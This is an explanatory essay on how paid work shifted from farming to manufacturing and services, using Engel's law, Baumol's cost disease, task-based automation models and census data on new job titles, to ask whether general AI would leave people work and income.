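# How human work moved away from necessities, and whether advanced AI would leave people a comparative advantage

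## What the question is and the terms it needs

Over the past two centuries, paid work in richer countries has moved away from growing food, making cloth and building houses. Most people there now work in services, many in jobs that did not exist a few generations ago. Economists and AI developers disagree about whether this movement can continue if AI and robots become able to do nearly every job. Some expect people to find new work, as they did after earlier waves of machines, while others expect machines to do the new work too.

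In October 2025 the podcaster Rowan Cheung put a thought experiment to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in *Sam Altman on Zero-Person AI Companies, Sora, AGI Breakthroughs, and more* (2025). Cheung said that a farmer of fifty years ago probably wouldn't believe that the internet would create a billion new desk jobs for people such as developers and marketers. Altman added that the farmer might also deny that those jobs were real work. A farmer grows food and keeps people alive, while a desk worker already has all the food he needs and, in the farmer's view, is "playing a game to fill your time". Altman said that people today might judge the jobs of the future in the same way. He had used an earlier version of the comparison in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), in which a subsistence farmer of a thousand years ago thinks that modern people have fake jobs.

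People infer from the story that work will move on again because it always has. Altman writes in his essay, "If history is any guide, we will figure out new things to do". Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, drew the same lesson from agriculture, electricity and the internet, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. Critics found this view complacent. Landymore, in *Sam Altman Says If Jobs Gets Wiped Out...*, took Altman to be telling people to stop worrying. But Altman said that the farmer made him less worried in one way and more worried in another, and that he had short-term worries about a fast transition.

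The story supports a fairly narrow conclusion. People are bad at imagining future jobs, so their failure to name any doesn't prove that there will be none. But the farmer was wrong because no machine of the time could do the new jobs, so they needed people.

### Why this time might differ

A tractor ploughs a field but can't keep the accounts of the firm that sells tractors. Earlier machines did some tasks and left others, and workers moved to the ones that were left. An essay from the IC² Institute at the University of Texas, *Will AI Really Replace Our Jobs?*, describes this as a ladder. Calculators took over arithmetic, and office workers climbed a step, to building spreadsheets and adjusting formulas. With AI that is better than people in every domain, the essay argues, no step remains that the AI could not fill, and so the historical record stops being a guide. (Its author still expects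 demand for human work to survive, on other grounds.)

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar argument in a January 2026 essay, calling AI a "general labor substitute for humans" (Fortune, 2026). Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* summarizes him as saying that the jobs that would normally appear after a wave of automation are mostly cognitive ones, which AI could also do. The economist Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, High Paying Jobs in the Age of AI*, gives "digital media marketing" as an example of a job that did not exist in 1950. If the next such speciality appears once AI is sufficiently general, software could do it from the first day.

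The economist Anton Korinek puts the same point into a formula. For the industrial age, Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, writes output as

Y = A · F(K, L)

where A is technology, K is capital such as factories and tools, and L is labour. Firms can build more capital, but the number of workers grows slowly, so labour is the scarce ingredient and its value rises. With AI that can do all human work, the formula becomes

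Y = A · F(K, L + M)

where M stands for machines, meaning AI computing and robots. The plus sign carries the whole argument. It means that a machine can stand in for a worker anywhere, so that labour becomes less scarce with every machine that firms add. Korinek reads the high value of labour as a feature of one period. Before the Industrial Revolution land was the scarce ingredient, and people were plentiful and poor. The plus sign is also an assumption, and a strong one, and much of the disagreement comes down to whether some human work escapes it.

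People often confuse this challenge with a complaint about speed. Cheung worried that AI would hit a billion knowledge workers before any new jobs appeared, and Amodei, at the event Lichtenberg covered, said that AI was moving faster than all previous technologies. Speed makes a transition painful but doesn't determine where it ends. A fast but narrow technology could bring a terrible decade and then a recovery, while a fully general one would raise this challenge even if it arrived slowly.

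The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan questions the premise. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he expects future jobs to be radically different from present ones, but argues that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. His objection is about how AI reaches the economy, so someone could agree with him about the coming decades and still want to know what would follow if machines eventually became able to do everything.

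### Away from necessities, and toward abstraction

The farmer's story mixes two changes in human work. Work has moved away from necessities such as food, clothing and shelter. It has also become more abstract, with people planning, designing, directing and interpreting instead of making things by hand. Altman's farmer objects to the first change, saying that nobody needs what the office worker produces, while Cheung's farmer is hearing about the second, in the form of people who sit at desks. The two changes are easy to confuse because a marketer's office job reflects both.

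A job can make one of these movements without the other. A massage therapist does work that is far from necessities but entirely manual. An agronomist, who studies soils and decides what to plant and how to fertilize it, does abstract work on food itself. A strawberry picker, who harvests food by hand, has made neither movement. Both movements are matters of degree. A chef in an expensive restaurant, for example, provides food, but not food his customers need to survive.

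The two changes also have different causes. Work moves away from necessities when people become rich enough to spend on other things, so that change depends on what buyers want. Work becomes more abstract when machines take over the physical handling and leave people the directing that machines can't yet do. AI directly threatens this more abstract work, but it doesn't stop people from wanting things beyond food and shelter.

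The two movements could therefore separate in future. Korinek thinks robots able to do any human task will probably take longer to arrive than AI able to do any cognitive task. In the meantime, people might move further from necessities while returning to work with their hands and bodies, with more massage therapists and fewer analysts. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts the opposite, a further move away from manual work, in which people would set the aims of AI systems, check their output, take on the liability when something goes wrong, and make meaning. Altman's reason for optimism in his essay depends on neither outcome. He thinks people are hard-wired to care about other people and care little about machines, which would favour a human singer as much as a human strategist.

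### Terms

A *task* is a unit of work, and a job is a bundle of tasks. An accounts clerk's tasks, for example, might include checking invoices, ringing suppliers who have overcharged and training new recruits. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) simplify by treating all human work as made of small, unchanging tasks that differ only in complexity, which makes the mathematics possible.

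*Automation* happens when a machine takes over a task that people used to do. Software that checks invoices automates one of a clerk's tasks but leaves the job in place. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) gives several reasons why an occupation can outlast the automation of many of its tasks: customers may want to deal with a person, an institution may need someone to hold accountable, or lower prices may bring in so many more customers that employment grows. Amodei has described a related effect. If AI does 90% of a job, the 10% left to people expands to fill their time, but this no longer happens once AI does the whole job.

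*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do every task people do for pay, directing robots where the task is physical. Some writers use the term for less capable AI. In the interview, Cheung reminded Altman of a definition under which AGI outperforms people at *most* economically valuable work, which leaves some work for people to move into. Korinek's definition covers cognitive work, and he adds robots as a separate assumption.

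The economist Pascual Restrepo offers a more exact definition. For any type of work, Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, writes the quantity that the economy completes as

X = L + Q/α

where L is the work that people do, Q is the computing capacity that goes into this type of work, and α is the capacity needed to replicate one unit of human work. If α is infinite, no computer can do the work at all. AGI means that α has become finite for every type of work. A finite number can still be enormous, and Restrepo insists on the difference between what AGI makes feasible and what would be sensible: it may be better to leave some tasks to people and use the computers elsewhere. He treats the human touch of a therapist in the same way, as something that a computer can make up for at a high cost. Readers who think that some patients would refuse any machine, however good, will want to reject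 that step.

*Compute* is the computing capacity that AI needs, and the available chips and power limit it at any moment. A data centre that spends an hour designing a drug can't spend the same hour answering a shop's e-mails. Restrepo, drawing on a 2023 estimate, puts the peak capacity of all computers at about 10²¹ operations per second, and that of one human brain at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. On those figures, all computers together would match between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. The range is wide because nobody knows how to measure a brain's computing capacity precisely.

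The *marginal product* of labour is the extra output from one more worker, or one more hour of work. If a bakery makes 200 loaves a day with four bakers and 230 with five, the fifth baker's marginal product is 30 loaves a day. In competitive markets the marginal product sets the wage, because an employer who paid the fifth baker more than those 30 loaves are worth would lose money, and a rival would hire the baker away if the pay were much less. In Korinek's account of the centuries before industry, each extra worker on a fixed amount of land added less output than the last, and population grew until a worker's marginal product was just enough to live on.

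The *labour share* is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital and land. If workers receive $60 billion of a country's $100 billion income, the labour share is 60%. In the United States it fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures that Crosby (2026) cites in *A new low for American workers*. Statisticians count labour income in more than one way, so published figures differ. *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (Common Dreams, 2026) gives one of the lower figures.

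*Post-scarcity* is a condition in which most goods cost almost nothing to produce. Recorded music is already close to this, since one more download costs almost nothing, but front-row concert seats are still scarce.

*Comparative advantage* is the ability to produce something at a lower opportunity cost than another producer, which means giving up less of the next best thing to make it. A producer can have a comparative advantage even if the other producer is better at everything.

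### Four questions that people run together

"Will AI take our jobs?" can mean at least four things: whether people will have any work, what that work will pay, what share of income it will bring them, or how well they will live. Answering one of these questions often leaves the others open.

Long before AI, people could have work without earning well. Nearly everyone worked in the subsistence economies that Korinek describes, and most of them had barely enough to survive. Altman's prediction that people will find plenty of things to do therefore does not settle how much they will earn, and it would hold even if those things were hobbies. Neither does his later remark, which Tangermann (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to...*, that people will be "much busier" than they expected after superintelligence. Amodei's essay warned of a lasting underclass of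 people with no job or with very low wages. Altman's predictions and Amodei's warning would both come true if people were busy but earned very low wages.

Pay and the labour share can move in opposite directions. Suppose national income is 100 and workers receive 60. Machines then raise national income to 1,000 and total wages to 90. If the number of workers stays the same, average pay rises by half while the labour share falls from 60% to 9%. In Restrepo's model, average wages eventually settle above their level before AGI, but the labour share falls toward zero because nearly all the growth goes to the owners of compute. This result describes a model economy in the very long run, but it shows that a collapsing labour share does not by itself mean that workers are getting poorer. Their smaller share may still matter for their political power, even when it doesn't reduce what they can buy.

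How well people live depends on what their money buys and whether they have income besides a wage. A pensioner can live comfortably without a job, and someone with a rising wage can be worse off if rent rises faster. Work also provides more than money. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) lists structure for the day, social ties, status and bargaining power among these other benefits, and argues that economists should separate the loss of paid tasks from the loss of roles that people value. A retired teacher who coaches the local football team has lost the paid tasks but kept something of the valued role, a difference that job counts would not record.

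## How work moved from farms to factories to services

In 1381, when officials listed men's occupations for a poll tax, about 78% of men in England and Wales farmed. In *How important was agriculture before and during the Industrial Revolution?*, the historian Shaw-Taylor (2024) uses wills, baptism registers and censuses to track the decline to 64% in 1601, 47% in 1701, 42% in 1813–20, 28% in 1851 and 11% in 1911. The series covers only men because early records of women's work are much patchier.

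England didn't go hungry as men left the land. In 1597–98, when almost two men in three farmed, famine killed between 1% and 2% of the population. In the 1690s, terrible weather cut harvests in England, Scotland and France. About a tenth of the population died in Scotland and in France, but hardly anyone seems to have starved in England, where fewer than half of men now farmed. Each farmer was producing more. Imported food became a major part of the British diet only after 1851, according to the Economic History Society's *The occupational structure of Britain c.1379-1911*. From then on, some of the farming that British workers gave up was done in other countries.

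Surprisingly few of these men went into factories, at least as a share of the workforce. *When did England and Wales industrialise?* (Shaw-Taylor, 2025) finds that 43% of men already made physical things in 1701, as weavers working at home, shoemakers, blacksmiths and builders. That share stayed almost flat until 1900. Water and steam power changed how people made things and greatly raised each worker's output, so manufacturing could grow without employing a larger share of men. *The growth of the service sector* (Shaw-Taylor, 2025) reports that the share of men working in services rose from 15% in 1801 to 36% in 1901, and by 1911 about one man in seven worked in transport alone. In 2021, 76% of all workers in the United Kingdom were in services.

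The United States started later and comes closer to the textbook sequence of farms, factories and services. The website HumanProgress, in *The changing nature of work*, puts the farming share at 90% in 1790, and the National Academies' *Colleges of Agriculture at the Land Grant Universities* (1995) gives 69% for 1840. For the twentieth century, Dimitri, Effland and Conklin (2005), in *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy*, report 41% in 1900, 16% in 1945 and 1.9% in 2000. (Other counts put the figure for 1900 at 38%.)

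| Share of workers | England and Wales, men | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | 42% (1813–20), 28% (1851), 11% (1911) | 69% (1840), 41% (1900), 1.9% (2000) |
| Manufacturing | about 43% from 1701 to 1900, including building | 15% (1880), 38% (1944), 8.5% (2019) |
| Services | 15% (1801), 36% (1901) | 31% (1900), 78% (1999) |

The American peak in manufacturing came during the Second World War, when factories were making weapons, so it overstates the peacetime level. The rise and later fall are still real, and Our World in Data shows the same pattern in ten of today's rich countries.

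Americans left farming because machines reduced the need for their labor and other work paid better. Farmers had 920,000 tractors in 1930 and 4.7 million in 1960, while their horses and mules fell from 18.7 million to 3 million. By the end of the century, a typical farm worker produced more than fifteen times as much as one in 1900. According to Dimitri and colleagues, farming employed 21.5% of workers in 1930 but produced only 7.7% of national output, so the average farm worker produced about a third as much value as the average worker in the whole economy. Many families left gradually, with one member taking a job in town, and by 2002, 93% of farm households had some off-farm income. The transition was difficult. Bankruptcies spread through the farm states after prices collapsed in 1920–21 (Effland and Dimitri, 2005, *Milestones in U.S. Farming and Farm Policy*), and the federal government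 began to support farm prices in 1933.

Late industrialisers went through the same change much faster. In South Korea about six workers in ten farmed in the early 1960s, and about one in twenty does now. Taiwan followed a similar course. Farming's share of the world's workers fell from 44% in 1991 to 28% in 2018, according to HumanProgress, but most workers in Burundi, Madagascar and Mozambique still farm.

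### Food, wages and hours

The average American family spent more than 40% of its budget on food in 1901 and spends about 13% today. Over the twentieth century, the hourly pay of American factory workers more than tripled after inflation. Working time fell from around 3,000 hours a year in 1870 to a little under 1,800 now, still far above the fifteen-hour week that the economist John Maynard Keynes forecast in 1930.

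People took part of the gain from higher productivity as free time and most of it as more goods and services. If Americans had been content with the goods of 1870, they could have worked very few hours, and former farm workers would have had little to do. They kept working because they and their neighbours kept finding more things to want. Some of the new work was in occupations that didn't exist when their grandparents were farming.

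### Why cheaper food did not mean more farming

People usually buy more of a thing when its price falls. One might therefore expect cheap food to be good for farm employment, in the way that cheap flights were good for the employment of cabin crew. Whether it is depends on a simple division:

farm workers = food produced ÷ food per farm worker

If each farm worker produces ten times as much, the number of farm workers grows only when people buy more than ten times as much food. A single country might sell that much by exporting, but the world as a whole cannot export, and people can eat only so much.

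The statistician Ernst Engel studied how much families of different incomes spent on food, and Bohr, Mestieri and Robert-Nicoud trace a large body of research on spending back to his 1857 work. *Engel's law* is the finding that richer households spend a smaller share of their income on food, even though they usually spend more money on it. Suppose a family with an income of $20,000 a year spends $8,000 of it, or 40%, on food. If its income doubles and its food bill rises to $12,000, food takes up only 30% of its income.

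Economists describe this with the *income elasticity* of a good, which is the percentage by which spending on it rises when income rises by 1%. They call a good a necessity if its elasticity is below one, which means its share of spending shrinks as people get richer, and a luxury if its elasticity is above one, which means its share grows. These labels don't measure how much people need a good, so dentistry may be a luxury and cigarettes a necessity.

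A hypothetical village has 100 workers, who all earn the same. A farm worker grows 1.25 units of food a year and the village eats 100 units, so 80 people farm. The other 20 cut hair, teach and play music, and each provides one unit of services a year. Machines then raise a farm worker's output tenfold, to 12.5 units. Demand for food rises by half, to 150 units, because the villagers eat more meat and waste more food. Twelve people can now grow all the food the village needs (150 ÷ 12.5).

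Farm employment has fallen from 80 workers to 12 while the harvest has grown by half. If wages are the only cost, food's share of the village's spending has also fallen from 80% to 12%. To keep all 80 farm workers busy, the villagers would need to eat 1,000 units, ten times as much as before.

The example's second assumption is that all 68 people who left farming found customers. The village now buys 88 units of services instead of 20, so its demand for haircuts, lessons and music has more than quadrupled. Engel's law explains why people leave farming, but not why others want the services they go on to provide.

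### Baumol's cost disease

A barber in the village gives as many haircuts a year as before, but the price of a haircut has risen. Before the machines, a year of farm work produced 1.25 units of food, so a barber had to earn roughly that much to make barbering worthwhile. Now a year of farm work produces 12.5 units, and a barber who still earned 1.25 would switch to farming. To keep any barbers, the villagers have to pay them ten times as much food for the same haircuts.

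This is *Baumol's cost disease*, which the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. Where productivity rises quickly, wages rise with it. Employers in other lines of work have to match those wages or lose their workers, even if their own productivity hasn't changed, so their prices go up. The standard example is a string quartet, which still takes four players as long to perform as it did two centuries ago, though their pay has risen many times over.

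Cost disease doesn't leave the villagers worse off. A haircut now costs ten times as much food, but the customer's wage has risen too, so paying for it takes the same fraction of a working day. It seems like a disease mostly to people who run schools, hospitals or orchestras, because they have to justify a bigger budget every year.

Rising service prices could drive customers away, so Baumol's effect moves workers into services only if buyers are reluctant to give services up. In an extreme case, the villagers would ignore Engel's law and always consume five units of food with every unit of services, as they did at the start. After the tenfold rise in farm productivity, about 29 people would farm and 71 would provide services. (To keep the five-to-one ratio, the 29 would grow some 357 units of food and the 71 would provide about 71 units of services.) Most of the farm workers would have moved,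 purely because services take so much more labour than food. This case is unrealistic, however, because the villagers would have to eat more than three and a half times as much as before.

Engel's law can also move workers out of farming without Baumol's cost disease. Suppose that machines make *every* worker in the village ten times as productive, including barbers and teachers. The price of services relative to food then stays the same, so there is no cost disease. If the villagers still want only 150 units of food, people leave farming because they have become rich, until 12 farm and 88 work in services, as in the earlier example.

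### Separating income from prices

In real economies both things happen together, since productivity has risen at different speeds in different industries while people were getting richer. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, built a model to separate them, and the journal *Econometrica* published it the following year. The model has three sectors: agriculture, manufacturing and services. For any two of them, i and j, its central equation is

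log(Sᵢ / Sⱼ) = (1 − σ) · log(Pᵢ / Pⱼ) + (1 − σ)(εᵢ − εⱼ) · log C + a constant

S is a sector's share of spending and P is its price. C is an index of real consumption, roughly how much people can afford after allowing for prices. The first term on the right is the price effect, which Baumol described, and the second is the income effect, which Engel described.

σ measures how readily buyers switch between sectors when prices change. When σ is below one, they switch little, so a sector that becomes more expensive takes a larger share of their spending. Each sector also has its own ε, which sets how strongly demand for it responds to rising consumption. If all the ε's were equal, the second term would vanish and getting richer would not change the mix of things people buy.

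Comin and colleagues estimated these numbers from 39 countries, including Ghana, Taiwan and the United States, with about 42 years of records per country from 1947 onward. After allowing for trade, they estimated σ at 0.50. With manufacturing's ε set at 1 for reference, their estimates of ε were 0.11 for agriculture and 1.21 for services. If C doubles while relative prices stay the same, spending on agriculture falls by about 27% relative to manufacturing, and spending on services rises by about 8%. If instead the price of services doubles relative to manufactured goods, the quantity of services people buy falls relative to manufactured goods, but their relative spending on services rises by about 41%.

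These estimates also account for the hump in manufacturing. As people get richer, manufacturing gains spending share from agriculture and loses it to services. The gains exceed the losses while food is still a large part of the budget. The estimates imply that, with relative prices constant, manufacturing's share keeps rising until food's share falls below about a quarter of services' share. In 2000, the income elasticity of manufactured goods was 1.15 in Tanzania, where they were still a luxury, and 0.95 in the Netherlands, where they had become a necessity.

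Income effects account for 98% of the change that the model predicts within countries in agricultural employment relative to manufacturing, and prices account for 2%. For services relative to manufacturing, the two effects overlap because incomes and prices tended to move together. Giving the whole overlap to prices leaves 73% for income. Comin and colleagues therefore conclude that income effects explain over 73% of structural change, which leaves roughly a quarter at most for relative prices. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas cites the published paper for a slightly higher income share, over 75%.

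People grew richer largely because machines made food and goods cheaper, as Imas points out, so this finding does not mean that technology mattered little. When the price of bread falls, a family can afford more of everything, and the equation counts that gain as income. It counts only the change in the price of bread relative to the price of a haircut as a price effect.

The percentages also describe only the changes that the model can predict. It reproduces 97% of the variation in agricultural employment relative to manufacturing, counting differences between countries as well as changes over time, but only 57% of the variation for services, which matter most for future jobs. The estimates also depend on the assumption that people's tastes didn't happen to shift at the same times as their incomes or relative prices. Comin and colleagues can't test this directly, but they get similar results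 when they analyze rich and poor countries separately. For coincidental shifts in taste to explain those results, they would have had to occur in the same way in both groups.

Timo Boppart, by contrast, found that income and prices mattered about equally in the postwar United States. The difference comes partly from how he grouped the sectors and partly from his model, which attributes more of the change to prices because it has buyers become less willing to switch away from services as the economy grows. When Comin and colleagues combined agriculture and manufacturing, as Boppart had, but kept their own equation, prices accounted for only 26% of the American change. So the direction of the income effect is well established, but its exact size depends on the model.

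A more important disagreement for the future is whether the income effect wears off. Many older models assumed that people need a fixed amount of food to subsist. Once people in those models are well above subsistence, getting richer hardly changes the mix of what they buy, and the movement of workers slows to a stop. But in records of American household spending from 1999 to 2010, Comin and colleagues found much the same response to income among households above and below the median, with elasticities for the average household of 0.37 for food at home, 0.83 for manufactured goods and 1.20 for services. A survey of households in India, which is far poorer, gave similar relative results. The income effect shows no sign of fading within the range that economists can observe, though nobody has data on people ten times richer than today's Americans.

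How these surveys classify purchases helps explain this. Food cooked at home counts as agriculture, while a restaurant meal counts as a service. A family that eats out more often can therefore keep spending more on dinner for a long time, but most of the extra money pays cooks, waiters and landlords, and little of it reaches farms.

### What richer households buy

People spend more on services as they get richer, but this doesn't prove that they spend more on other people's work. Services include nursing, which is nearly all labour, and also the renting of flats, which is nearly all buildings and land.

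Hubmer (2018), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, measured this directly for the United States. Hubmer first worked out what share of the price of each of several hundred goods and services ends up as somebody's pay, counting pay all along the supply chain. The labour in a car, for example, includes the work of the people who made the steel and of the accountants the car company hired, so the figure doesn't change if the company moves its cleaners to an outside contractor. Hubmer then matched these figures to the spending of 91,894 households between 1980 and 2015, and calculated what share of each household's spending paid for labour.

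The labour share of spending was 6 to 8 percentage points higher for a household at the 90th percentile of income than for one at the 10th. If $53 of every $100 the poorer household spends ends up as wages, about $60 of the richer household's $100 does. The pattern held in every decade of the data, and Hubmer kept the finding in the version *Econometrica* published in 2023. If people's tastes don't change as they get richer, economic growth should shift spending toward labour.

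A gap of 6 to 8 points is not enormous given how differently those households live, and it is about the same size as the fall in the American labour share over recent decades. It is also uncertain how well the spending of today's rich predicts what everyone will buy in the future. A lawyer can afford a personal trainer partly because the trainer earns less than the lawyer. If everybody's wages rose together, the trainer would cost more too, and some future lawyers might use a video instead. Hubmer compares people who face the same prices at the same time, which isolates the effect of income but leaves out this response to higher prices.

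Growth also benefits some workers more than others. *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* finds that as people get richer, their spending shifts toward industries that employ many high-skilled and low-skilled workers but relatively few in between. An expensive hospital, for example, employs both surgeons and cleaners. In the study's model, rising and more unequal incomes explain 42% of the increase in high-skilled workers' relative wages between 1980 and 2016, and 210% of the increase for low-skilled workers. The second figure exceeds 100% because other forces were holding low-skilled wages down.

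Cheaper equipment gives firms a reason to use machines in place of workers. Hubmer estimated that when equipment gets cheaper, firms use so much more of it that the part of their revenue going to capital rises. Labour's share fell furthest in the goods whose production used the most equipment. According to Hubmer, the effect of cheaper equipment and the demand of richer consumers, which pushes labour's share up, roughly cancelled out until the early 1980s, so labour's share of American income stayed fairly steady for decades. The price of equipment relative to consumer goods then began to fall by around 6% a year instead of 3%. The demand of richer consumers still pushed labour's share up, but not enough to offset this faster fall, and the share dropped by about 5 percentage points between 1982 and 2007.

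### When spending does not become work

For two centuries, money that people no longer needed for food mostly went to pay other people. The model of Comin and colleagues has a second equation that makes the link between spending and jobs explicit. In each sector,

workers = labour's share of revenue × spending ÷ the wage

Suppose consumers move $100 billion of spending from food to a new service that pays 60% of its revenue to workers, who earn $50,000 each. The service would employ 1.2 million people. If it paid only 1% of its revenue to workers, it would employ 20,000. Consumer demand for the service and the income effect are equally strong in both cases.

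The model keeps each sector's labour share constant. This is a reasonable simplification for the decades after 1947, when software couldn't teach a class or keep a company's books by itself, but advanced AI puts that assumption in doubt. The model's estimates can help predict what people would buy if AI made them much richer, but not whether people or machines would do the work.

The same goes for Baumol's cost disease, which draws workers into teaching and nursing because productivity in those jobs rises slowly. If AI raised productivity there as fast as everywhere else, those services would stop getting more expensive relative to other things, and the cost disease would stop creating jobs in them. The income effect is more robust in one way, because it doesn't need any sector to lag behind. In the village, spending moved to services even when barbers became ten times as productive, but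 people were still cutting the hair. If a machine did it, the villagers would spend their money on haircuts as before, but none of the 68 former farm workers would earn a living from it.

*Automation, New Technology and Non-Homothetic Preferences* (Struck and Velic, 2019) proposes that labour has kept a substantial share of income through centuries of automation because demand keeps moving to more sophisticated goods. This shift will continue to protect workers only if the newer goods require human labour that machines can't already replace. Korinek's plus sign, which lets a machine replace a worker anywhere, implies that eventually no such goods will be left. Imas expects some to remain because buyers will want a person to provide them.

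The historical pattern therefore depends on people turning, as they get richer, to goods and services that still need human labour, and not just on their always wanting more. The amount of labour needed can vary, and it has already fallen. In Hubmer's data, each dollar spent by households with the same real income paid for less labour in the 2010s than in the 1980s, mainly because producers of most goods had come to use less of it.

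## How new tasks replaced automated ones

An insurance company sold much the same product in 2000 as in 1950, but it needed far fewer typists, and it employed database administrators, whose job didn't exist in 1950. Changes like these happen inside an industry, so the shift in spending from farms to factories to services can't explain them. Economists explain them by looking at which tasks machines have taken over and which new ones people have taken up.

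The approach goes back to a 2003 paper by the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane on what computers did to American jobs. Economists who follow it usually sort tasks into three groups. *Routine* tasks follow rules that can be written down in full, such as adding up invoices or sorting letters by postcode. *Manual* tasks, such as cleaning a hotel room or serving a table, need dexterity, eyesight and common sense. *Abstract* tasks, such as choosing a cancer patient's treatment or leading a team, need judgement about cases that differ from one another. Cleaning hotel rooms is very repetitive, but it is not routine in this sense because nobody could write a complete set of rules for it. Long division is routine, even though many people find it hard.

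Before AI, computers could do only routine tasks, because a programmer had to spell out every step. *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (Autor, 2024) explains this limit with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell. A child who learns to ride a bicycle by trial and error can't explain how she does it, so she couldn't tell a programmer which steps to write.

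Clerks and assembly workers were the most exposed to automation because their employers had already reduced much of their work to rules. In 1911 the management theorist Frederick Winslow Taylor described workplaces where managers planned each man's work at least a day ahead and gave most men complete written instructions. Doctors, lawyers and managers gained because computers made information cheaper and left them more time for decisions. Cleaners and waiters kept their jobs but now competed with people who would once have become clerks, which in Autor's view held down their already low pay.

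For most of the twentieth century, the range of human jobs did not shrink and the labour share did not steadily fall. Both would have happened if this account were complete, because machines would have taken over task after task while people crowded into whatever was left.

### The race between automation and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, explain this by adding new tasks that people do better than machines. Automation *displaces* workers from old tasks, and new tasks *reinstate* them. The model lines up all tasks in order, with the ones that suit machines best at the bottom and the newest at the top. In its simplest version, where every task always takes the same share of spending,

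labour share = N − I

N is the position of the newest task, and I is the position of the highest task that machines do. The line of tasks always has length one, so when a new task is added at the top, an old one drops off the bottom.

Suppose that an economy has 100 tasks of equal value, of which machines do 40 and people do 60. Firms then automate ten more. Later, someone invents ten new tasks that only people can do, and they replace the ten oldest, which machines were doing. (The output figures in the table are invented.)

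| | N | I | Labour share | Output | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.0 | 0.4 | 60% | 100 | 60 |
| After automation | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50% | 110 | 55 |
| After the new tasks | 1.1 | 0.5 | 60% | 120 | 72 |

In this model, automation always lowers the labour share, but not always wages. Here it raised output by only 10%, so total wages fell from 60 to 55. If it had raised output by 30%, they would have risen to 65. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that brilliant machines threaten wages less than "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service, which are only slightly cheaper or better than the workers they replace. New tasks raise both output and the labour share, so they always raise total wages.

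As horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread across American farms, labour's share of farm income fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870. Labour's share of industrial income rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% in 1890, which Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute to new kinds of factory and office jobs. Industry also paid out more of its income as wages than farming did, so workers as a group gained as activity moved from farms to industry.

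Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated displacement and reinstatement in the United States since the Second World War. For each industry, they took the change in labour's share of income and subtracted the part that wages and the cost of capital could explain. They counted a negative remainder as displacement and a positive one as reinstatement.

| Effect on total wages per person, per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
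|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Productivity growth | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Actual growth in total wages per person | +2.5% | +1.33% |

For forty years after the Second World War, new tasks almost exactly offset the demand for labour lost to automation, and wages grew with productivity. After 1987, automation sped up and the creation of new tasks slowed, and by 2017 this imbalance had cut the demand for labour by about 10%. Slower productivity growth held wages back even more.

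Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred new tasks from changes in labour's share rather than observing them directly. Their method assumes competitive markets, in which only tasks and prices can change that share. If firms became better at holding down wages or charging high prices, the method would count the resulting fall in labour's share as automation. They did find that their estimates correlate across industries with separate measures of automation and new tasks, which makes their interpretation more plausible.

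### Counting new jobs

Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, looked for new work directly in the US Census Bureau's internal index of some 30,000 job titles. Americans describe their occupation to the census in their own words, and coders use the index to assign each answer to one of a few hundred official occupations. When coders keep meeting a title that isn't in the index, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. The researchers dated each new title by comparing successive editions of the index up to 2018. They excluded rewordings of existing titles, such as "software applications developer", which was added when "software developer" was already listed.

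The new titles include airplane designer (1950), mental-health counselor (1970), artificial intelligence specialist (2000) and sommelier (2010). A title enters the index when a job becomes common, which can be long after somebody first does it. Orville and Wilbur Wright called themselves inventors of aeroplanes in the 1910 census, four decades before airplane designer entered the index, and people served wine for a living well before 2010. "New work" in this research therefore often means an old activity that has grown large enough, or demanding enough, to become a speciality.

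By this measure, about 60% of Americans working in 2018 were in specialities that had appeared since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers. The Census Bureau doesn't publish how many people hold each title, so Autor and colleagues estimated the shares by assuming that if a tenth of the titles in an occupation were new, a tenth of its workers held them.

The same four researchers later gained access to confidential survey records in which people describe their own jobs. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18.3% of workers in 2011–2023 held jobs introduced since 1970. Their earlier method would have put the figure at about one in three. That method overestimates the share because it treats a new job title as fully staffed from the day it enters the index, but people take years to move into new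 jobs.

The 60% figure is therefore probably too high. But reducing it in the same proportion would be wrong, because the error should be smaller for titles from the 1940s and 1950s, which workers have had more time to take up. The direct count also tends to be too low, since the researchers treated any doubtful match as old work. Even at 18%, almost one worker in five has a job that the census did not list half a century ago.

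### Which technologies created new work

New work could have come from the same inventions that destroyed old work, or from different ones. To find out, Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents issued from 1920 to 2018 with census titles, which describe what each occupation produces, and with the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a government handbook that describes what workers in each occupation do. They used software to convert each text into numbers that represent its meaning, measured how close each patent was to each description, and kept the closest 15% of matches.

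They called a patent *augmentation* if it came close to an occupation's products, because it probably improved or extended what those workers could offer. They called it *automation* if it came close to the workers' tasks. The same patent could augment one occupation and automate another. A 1999 patent for strengthening and repairing fingernails, for example, augmented the occupation that includes fingernail technicians, while a 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat automated the work of laundries.

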